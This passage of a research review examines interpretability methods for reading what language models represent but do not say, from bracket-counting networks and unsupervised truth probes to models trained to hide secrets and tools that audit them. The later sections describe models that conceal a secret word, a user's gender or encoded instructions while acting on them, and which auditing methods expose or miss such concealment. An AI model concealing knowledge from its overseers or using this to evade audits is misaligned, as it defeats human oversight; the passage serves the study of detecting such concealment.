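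The researchers argued that the intact network is nearly certain of every answer, so each error that scrubbing causes incurs a huge penalty, while the constant model is never certain. One test gives this some support. The scrubbed network had a loss of 0.56, about the same as the constant model's, but it classified 87% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". A critic replied that others had little reason to care about scores worse than a constant model's without much more justification. The accuracy figures suggest that the explanation captured part of the mechanism, but a reader who saw only "88% recovered" would have overestimated how much.

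A less obvious weakness of causal scrubbing may matter more for detecting depth. The method does not clearly penalise an explanation that names the wrong property if that property is closely correlated with the right one. The researchers note that the first explanation's score of 88% would not by itself have shown that anything was missing. Exact depth and "depth above zero" are also correlated, so an explanation that confused them might score well too.

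More detailed claims could even raise the score. When the researchers specified which parts of the vector mattered to the head that checks endings, the loss recovered rose from 77% to 84%. They did not count this as an improvement, because the more detailed claim let them draw different parts of one vector from different strings, which diluted stray signs of imbalance that their explanation had missed.

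### Methods that fail on unfamiliar strings

A method can also describe a network well on familiar strings but mislead on new ones. Friedman and colleagues simplified Dyck networks by keeping only a few directions of the queries and keys, and the simplified versions usually generalised worse than the original. At depths 11 and 12, beyond the training limit of 10, the original sometimes closed brackets correctly where a version with eight directions failed.

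Another simplification had the opposite effect. Friedman and colleagues replaced the second layer's attention with a version that put all its weight on the highest-scoring bracket. The simplified network closely matched the original except on deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who studied only the simplified network would have overestimated how well the original handled deep nesting.

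The analysis suggests that the strongest directions capture coarse properties, such as whether depth is odd or even, which may be enough for easy strings. Researchers testing a depth detector should therefore report results on deeper strings and unfamiliar bracket patterns separately, because an average dominated by familiar strings could hide failures on them.

### Features found without labels

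Probes learn from the true depths, which nobody would have for a fact that a model withheld. Sparse autoencoders do not need them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each internal vector x using a few features from a long learned list, and then rebuilds the vector:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here σ sets negative numbers to zero, f contains the strength of each feature and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. One version keeps only the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

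Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained sparse autoencoders on two-layer transformers, including one for Dyck strings with two bracket types. They found features that switched on above a certain depth. In one example, the average depth was 8.3 and the feature switched on above 11. Other features took related values at an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket. Menon and colleagues conclude that the network keeps some form of counter, although a feature that switches on above 11 does not distinguish a depth of 3 from a depth of 4.

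The bracket network wrote legal strings more than 99% of the time with its original vectors. With the rebuilt vectors, it did so about half the time on average under the best settings, and almost never under several others. The rebuilt vectors had lost something the network needed to write legal strings. If a sparse autoencoder found no depth feature in such a network, that would be poor evidence that the network did not represent depth.

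The autoencoder learned its features without labels, but Menon and colleagues identified the depth features by comparing them with the known depths. A fair test would require someone to pick out the depth features without seeing the true depths.

The researchers then tested whether some features affected the output, but they did not test the depth features in the bracket network. In a network that wrote arithmetic expressions with the operator first, such as `+ × 2 3 4`, one feature switched on when exactly one more expression was needed. After `+ × 2 3`, for example, the sum still needs its second term. Forcing this feature to a high, zero or negative value did not change how many expressions the network wrote in any of the four examples they give. The network completed each example correctly, so it must have kept track of what was missing. The feature was probably just correlated with the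 number of missing expressions, while the network relied on something else.

A training penalty that favours features with predictable effects helped in a network for simple English sentences, where a feature for adjectives then influenced which words came next. The penalty produced no such features for brackets or arithmetic. Menon and colleagues think this is because those tasks rely more on attention, while the penalty favours features that act through the MLP block.

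### Comparing trained networks with programs

In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao tested whether a normally trained transformer learns the algorithm that a RASP-like program specifies. Their task, adding one to a binary number, involves no brackets, but the experiment compares probes and interventions on the same variables.

For each digit, the program uses the original digit, a carry and the new digit. The carry is 1 if every digit further to the right is 1, and the new digit differs from the original exactly when the carry is 1. This changes the last three digits of 1011, giving 1100.

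For each variable, Lu and colleagues searched the trained network for a direction along which copying the value from one run to another would change the output as the program predicts. For 16-digit numbers, copying along these directions gave the predicted output 96% to 98% of the time. Linear probes could read the variables with at least 97% accuracy, but copying along the probes' directions gave the predicted output only 68% to 82% of the time (chance was 50%). A probe can therefore read a variable that the network uses and still find a poor direction for changing it. This is another reason not to conclude that the network doesn't use a depth just because an edit along a probe's direction has little effect.

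Some of the evidence for the program is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The new digit is the network's output, so some direction near the end has to control it whatever algorithm the network uses. Replacing the rule for the new digit with a wrong one reduced success to chance, but this is little evidence about the earlier steps. Applying the program to a network trained to subtract one was a better control. Both tasks require retrieving the original digit, and the success rate for that variable was still 97%. The rate for the carry, which follows a different rule in subtraction, fell to 54%.

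Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recovered programs without specifying them in advance. Their method rewrites a trained transformer as an equivalent program, which can be millions of lines long. It then removes whatever has little effect on the output and replaces learned matrices with simple ones where possible. They count it as a success if the short program makes the same predictions as the network at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

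The method succeeded on 9 of the 14 formal languages for which a network generalised to longer strings, and failed on all 3 for which no network did. For Dyck strings with one bracket type, it worked when the maximum depth was 2, 4 or 12. It failed at a maximum depth of 3 because the network did not work with a simplified form of layer normalisation.

The program for a cap of 4 has only four lines. It averages the symbols so far, including a start token, and applies these rules:

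- Another bracket may open if openings minus closings is less than four times the number of start tokens.
- A bracket may close if there have been more openings than closings.
- The string may end if the two numbers are equal.

As in the start-token method described earlier, the network works with each symbol's share of the average. It can compare these shares directly, so it doesn't need to store the depth as a separate number. The recovered program would therefore be a better standard than the true depth for scoring a detection method.

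This standard is imperfect because it can differ from the network on up to a tenth of inputs. Huang and colleagues also favoured the networks that generalised best, whose internal workings may be unusually tidy. Wen and colleagues found much more variety among networks that performed well on inputs of the lengths they were trained on.

### A proposed test with four groups

None of these experiments distinguishes methods that detect a depth the network uses from methods that detect any readable depth. Doing so would require four kinds of network and a task in which exact depth matters.

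One possible task adds a marker for each depth to an ordinary bracket language, with `a` legal only at depth 1, `b` only at depth 2 and `c` only at depth 3. After `([`, a correct network must allow `b` but not `a` or `c`. A separate question symbol prompts the network to output the depth as a number. The network can use the correct depth to choose markers even if it outputs the wrong number.

| Group | Is depth readable? | Does it affect the next symbol? | Is the stated depth right? |
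|---|---|---|---|
| Used and reported | yes | yes | yes |
| Used and misreported | yes | yes | usually not |
| Readable but unused | yes | no | usually not |
| Absent | no | no | usually not |

Researchers could build the first two groups by training networks on the markers and giving them right or wrong answers to the question. The unused group could learn ordinary bracket strings without markers, with extra training to make depth readable and a penalty, like the one Gupta and colleagues used, if changing the represented depth affected the output. The absent group could learn strings in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Huang and colleagues found that some languages of this kind need no attention, so researchers could switch attention off to keep information about earlier brackets from reaching the current position.

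All three groups that give wrong answers should follow the same rule, perhaps giving a number based on the string's length. Otherwise a method could identify the group from the answers alone. Depth should also be equally easy to read in the used and unused groups, or a method could tell them apart by the strength of the signal.

Before running a detection method, the researchers would have to intervene on the networks to confirm which groups use depth. Changing the internal depth from 3 to 2 should make the networks that use depth treat `b` as legal instead of `c`, and should have no effect on the others. A single edit with no effect is weak evidence that depth is unused, so the researchers should also erase depth from the networks thought not to use it until newly fitted probes cannot read it, and check that the next-symbol predictions stay the same.

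The method would receive the networks and strings, but not the true depths or the groups. It would flag a network if it inferred that the network used a different depth from the one the network output, and it would also have to report the inferred depth. It would probably need to be fitted to each network separately. McCann found that a sparse autoencoder trained on one bracket network failed on others until a rotation aligned their internal vectors.

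Suppose there are 100 networks in each group and two methods produce the following results. **These numbers are invented.**

| Group | Flagged by method A | Flagged by method B |
|---|---|---|
| Used and reported | 3 | 4 |
| Used and misreported | 95 | 80 |
| Readable but unused | 93 | 10 |
| Absent | 2 | 3 |

Method A finds 95% of the networks that misreport a depth they use, and it rarely flags a network without depth. But it flags the unused group almost as often, so its flag hardly helps to distinguish use from readability. If π is the share of misreporting networks among those two groups, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate on the unused group, then the chance that a flagged network really uses the depth is

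hπ / (hπ + f(1 − π)).

If the two groups are equal in size, 51% (95/188) of the networks that method A flags use the depth, compared with 50% of all the networks tested. For method B the share is 89% (80/90), even though B misses one misreporting network in five. If only a tenth of the networks used the depth, the shares would be 10% for A and 47% for B, so even with B, about half of the flagged networks would be false positives.

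The choice of comparison networks could hide A's weakness. If a benchmark had 190 networks without depth and only 10 with an unused depth, A would raise about 13 false alarms in 200, or 7%, and would look excellent. The test should therefore report each group separately.

Results like A's would support the view that bracket tasks mostly expose unreliable methods. Someone who thinks any readable value counts as knowledge could still reject the label "false alarm", but would have to accept that the method cannot distinguish values the network uses from values it doesn't. Results like B's would be evidence that a method can make this distinction, particularly if researchers had built the groups in several different ways. If a method did well on ordinary miscounting but missed the misreporting networks, that would support the view that miscounting is the wrong kind of gap between representation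 and output to study.

The test would need many separately trained networks, because a thousand strings from one network mostly show how that network behaves. If a method raised no false alarms on 20 unused networks, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. No number of networks would show whether a network trained to misreport depth resembles one that misreports for some other reason.

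None of the studies described so far has scored a method on all four groups. Lu and colleagues compared a trained network with an untrained one, and Gupta and colleagues had some components that their networks used and some that went unused. McCann's networks both track depth and output it, so they could be a starting point for the first group. The amount of computing should be manageable. Gupta and colleagues usually trained each network in one to eight hours on a single graphics processor, so 400 networks of similar size would take roughly 400 to 3,200 processor-hours.

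## Do results on brackets and counts carry over to models that conceal what they know?

Miscounting is only one way a model can hold an answer it does not give. Some models can recognise the right answer to a factual question but almost never produce it, and others have learned to hide a fact they act on. If methods perform the same way on these models as on counting tasks, there is less reason to doubt that miscounting is a suitable case to study.

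### Searching for truth without labels

An ordinary probe needs true labels, which nobody has for a fact that only the model knows. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which replaces the labels with a rule of logic: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Applied to a list of words, it would work like this:

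1. Write out a yes-or-no question twice, such as "Does this list contain eleven items?", once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run the model on both versions and save an internal vector for each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last.
4. Train a linear probe to turn each vector into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

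The training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about one, and the second is small when at least one probability is close to zero. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04. If both probabilities are 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25, so a probe that always outputs 0.5 does not achieve a low loss. The loss does not determine which of the two answers means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the more accurate one.

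CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. In another test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. Most of the other models were not misled, so the evidence that CCS could find knowledge behind a wrong answer came mainly from UnifiedQA.

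Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss without detecting truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether the list mentions apples, let h be 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't. Setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero, so a probe that detects mentions of apples gets a perfect score.

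The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the 50 training runs detected the added word perfectly. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They concluded that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent. In a counting task, the most prominent feature could easily be the length of the prompt.

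Later work tried to repair or replace CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changed the normalisation step to deal with prominent features other than truth. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used a different algorithm but found a similar limit. The algorithm did no better than guessing on a task designed to be impossible, in which the "better" poem was whichever one mentioned the sun. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that prominent features still lowered the accuracy of every method tested. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, nearly all the methods followed political leaning more closely than correctness. Better models would not remove this problem, because it comes from the lack of labels.

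### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight base models on 12 tasks, one task at a time, to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, when the prompt mentions Bob, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For 12 + 34, it rejects 46 and accepts 56.

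Their hardest test trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, and calculated

gap recovered = (A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor).

A, the probe's AUROC, is compared with a floor and a ceiling. The floor, 0.53 on average, comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling, 0.87, comes from one trained to predict the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of "true" and "false" versions, recovered 75% of the gap when trained on easy questions. CCS recovered 54% when trained on the same questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, although its main advantage was supposed to be that it could use unlabelled ones.

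The case for counting tasks assumes that the truth can stay readable in much the same form when the output is wrong. These results support that assumption, but they depended on the layer and on how the questions were worded. Probes in the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, while those in later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answers. When Mallen and colleagues varied the phrasing for one model, average recovery fell from 63% to 41%, and CCS recovered nothing.

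The most similar counting experiment had a worse result. Ait Hou and colleagues' probe failed on lists longer than those in its training data. The comparison is rough because the correct counts for longer lists were absent from that data, whereas the quirky models' questions always have the same two answers. A closer comparison would be to train a probe only on lists that a model counts correctly and test it on lists of the same lengths that the model miscounts.

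A quirky model probably uses the truth when it answers for Bob in some tasks but not in others. To accept 56 as the answer to 12 + 34, it most likely has to work out 46 first. In another task, the question is whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, but the answer for Bob depends only on the city's longitude, so the model could answer without using the latitude.

### Facts that a model recognises but does not produce

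*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) also looked for unexpressed knowledge, but in models that nobody had trained to err. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The probes used the vectors at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the probe had an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia questions, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the model's output probabilities. On mathematics, the figures were 0.92 and 0.71. When the probe chose among 30 sampled answers to the same question, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of error.

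A probe that detects a wrong answer need not know the right one, since it might only detect uncertainty. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore defined knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks the possible answers to one question:

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

A model has hidden knowledge if some method that uses its internal vectors gives a higher average K than every method that uses only its output probabilities. K is the share of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer, in which a method ranks the right answer higher. In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Two right answers and four wrong ones made eight pairs. The model's probability of producing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, for a K of 0.375. Asking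 the model whether each answer was true gave 0.625, and a probe on its internal vectors gave 1.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions, with 1,000 sampled answers for each. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based method, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. They compared the probe with only three output-based methods, but the definition covers all possible ones, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

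Factual questions often avoid one of the main problems with counts, which is that a probe can add up the items in a list by itself. Questions about whom someone married, another type in the study, do not normally name the spouse. A probe trained on other questions has to get that information from the model, unless it can predict the right answer from how plausible it looks. The bus question is a weaker case because it contains the word "Volvo", which is itself a right answer.

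Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a similar gap between a model's answers and what a probe could detect, but much of it was already visible in the model's output scores. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether conclusions followed from a set of premises, and it answered "YES" all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" alone gave 0.89. The score for "YES" was usually lower for invalid conclusions, but it always stayed above the score for "NO". Shifting the decision threshold by a fixed amount raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage almost disappeared (0.989 against 0.980).

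They also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to what Orgad and colleagues did. A baseline that used ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted which of these conclusions were correct as well as the probes did, or better.

The threshold test would be easy to adapt to counting. If a model favours even numbers, a researcher could subtract each number's average score before choosing the highest-scoring one. If this corrected most of the errors, the count must have reached the output scores, and a researcher could recover it without a probe.

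### Models trained to keep a secret

The clearest cases of concealment come from Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three kinds of model:

- *Taboo* models give hints about a secret word but never say it.
- *User Gender* models give advice suited to a man or a woman, but deny knowing the user's gender.
- *Secret Side Constraint* models follow instructions written in Base64, a simple text encoding, without revealing what the instructions are.

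On tasks that required the secret, the models that concealed it did about as well as the original models with the secret in the prompt. This is good evidence that they act on what they hide. None of the counting studies has shown that when a model gives a wrong count, it acts on a different count that it represents but does not output.

A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret using one method at a time. The most effective methods needed no access to the internal vectors. One was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, this method succeeded more than 90% of the time for gender and the encoded instructions. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less, and almost no method worked for Taboo.

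Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the internal methods did worse because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may be missing from its vectors then. The same methods helped more on ordinary prompts, where the model gave hints or advice. Counting does not test for this difficulty, because the list is in the prompt and the question asks for its length, so the count is most likely to be present where a probe is applied.

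Training a secret into a model can also make it too easy to find. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, had recovered the secret word from an earlier Taboo model with both prompts and internal methods. In a draft of the later study, the internal methods again worked very well on Taboo, but the researchers traced this to the narrow training data, which had biased the model's vectors towards the secret. They fixed the problem by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

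Other studies confirm that the training matters. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that those trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that a classifier cannot tell the trained model's written reasoning from the original model's. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that already censor some topics, so that no secret has to be built in.

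### Tools that describe vectors in words

Newer tools answer questions about a model's vectors in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a copy of a language model to do this. They insert a vector v from the model under study into the oracle's own vector h at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

The oracle then answers a written question, such as what the secret word is. It was trained on about a million examples, including tasks that involved predicting nearby text and answering questions about a model's instructions, but none used vectors from secret-keeping models. It named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. On the encoded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often guesses wrongly with no sign of uncertainty.

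An oracle can succeed for the wrong reason, much as a counting probe can. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the vector and answer from that. Given a list of eleven words, it could recover the words and count them itself. Reconstructing the prompt would not reveal the Taboo word, which appears nowhere in it.

Natural language autoencoders use one model to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on Taboo models, which each hide a secret word, and checked how often each word also came up for models with other secrets. Most words came up much more often for the right model, but "book" came up often for all of them, so finding it was weak evidence that it was the secret. Similarly, a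 tool that tended to answer "ten" would often be right on lists of ten items even if it hadn't detected the count.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds a check that would also suit counting tasks. It tests whether the autoencoders' descriptions reveal a writer's age group or native language, and asks the model for the same information in 32 phrasings to see whether it could have answered directly. Further training does not always make such tools more reliable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles trained on vectors from secret-keeping models can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

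### Four differences from miscounting

| Case | Who knows the truth? | Does the model act on the hidden value? | Did training cause the gap? | Does black-box questioning close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounting | anyone who counts | not shown when the answer is wrong | partly, by accident | numbering the items works, but may produce a new count |
| Quirky models | the researchers | probably in some tasks | yes, on purpose | yes, by changing "Bob" to "Alice" |
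| Hidden facts | anyone who looks them up | not shown | not on purpose | partly, by asking whether an answer is true |
| Secret-keeping models | the researchers | yes | yes, on purpose | usually, except for Taboo |

In all four cases somebody knows the correct answers, because scoring a method requires them. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is about facts that nobody can check, so none of these cases reproduces its hardest part. Mallen and colleagues come closest, because they train their probe without the answers to the hard questions.

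The second column matters most for the objection that miscounting is the wrong kind of gap. Secret-keeping models meet the condition that miscounting models have not been shown to meet, and internal methods had the most trouble with them. This does not prove that acting on a secret makes it harder to read, because the secret-keeping models also learned to refuse, and the methods had to find a word or an instruction without labelled examples of it.

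As the last column shows, prompts that start the model's answer are among the best ways to extract a secret, but they do not correct miscounting. Datta and colleagues' letter-counting prompts already had this form, and the models still completed them wrongly. A miscounting model may have no way to turn its count into the right word, whereas a secret-keeping model can state its secret once something gets around the refusal.

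### Does the best method stay the best?

No study seems to score the same set of methods on both miscounting and concealment. Researchers have used each of linear probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders on both kinds of task, but with different models, labels and measures of success. *MechELK* (2026) reports that its method identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the output was "incorrect or evasive". This figure combines incorrect and evasive outputs, so it does not show whether the method works equally well on both.

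The closest evidence comes from the quirky models, because five of their tasks are arithmetic. The table gives the simple average of the gap recovered on those five and on four language tasks. It leaves out two tasks whose floor and ceiling were too close for the scores to mean much.

| Probe | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, paired | 78% | 73% |
| Logistic regression | 75% | 64% |
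| Difference in means, paired | 65% | 79% |
| Difference in means | 64% | 72% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 63% | 60% |
| CCS | 52% | 63% |
| Clustering of pairs | 51% | 67% |

The rank correlation between the columns is 0.5, which could easily be chance with only seven methods. Ordinary logistic regression came second on language but fifth on arithmetic. These models all learned their errors in the same way, so the table covers only a change of subject. A change from accidental errors to deliberate concealment could alter the ranking more.

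Other results are also reason for caution. Orgad and colleagues found that error detectors trained on one task rarely outperformed the output probabilities alone on a different kind of task. In the secret-keeping models, the logit lens was the best of the earlier internal methods for the secret word and the encoded instructions, but sparse autoencoders were best for gender. Since the ranking changed between secrets in the same study, a ranking on counts is unlikely to reliably predict which methods work best on secrets.

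### When failure on a count matters

Supporters of counting tasks can reply that methods don't need to rank the same on these tasks as on models that conceal what they know. They could argue that if a method fails when the right answer is known exactly, there is little reason to trust it when nobody can check its results.

Failure on a bracket or counting task is a good argument against a method that is supposed to read whatever a model represents, as long as the model does represent the value being tested. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, relies on a character count to break lines. If an activation oracle for that model could not give even a rough character count, there would be less reason to believe the oracle's account of the model's goals. The same argument applies to CCS. Farquhar and colleagues exposed its weakness using an added word and a known answer.

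Failing these tasks does not count against a method with a narrower purpose. A detector trained to recognise deception should not flag an accidental miscount, and writing the start of the model's answer can reveal a secret without correcting a count. Failure is also weak evidence if the model may never have had the exact number, as with lists too long for it to count. Even a general tool might be too imprecise to tell eleven from twelve but good enough to tell whether a model is treating its user as a man or a woman. In that case, the failure is a reason to distrust the tool's numbers, but its other answers would need separate tests.
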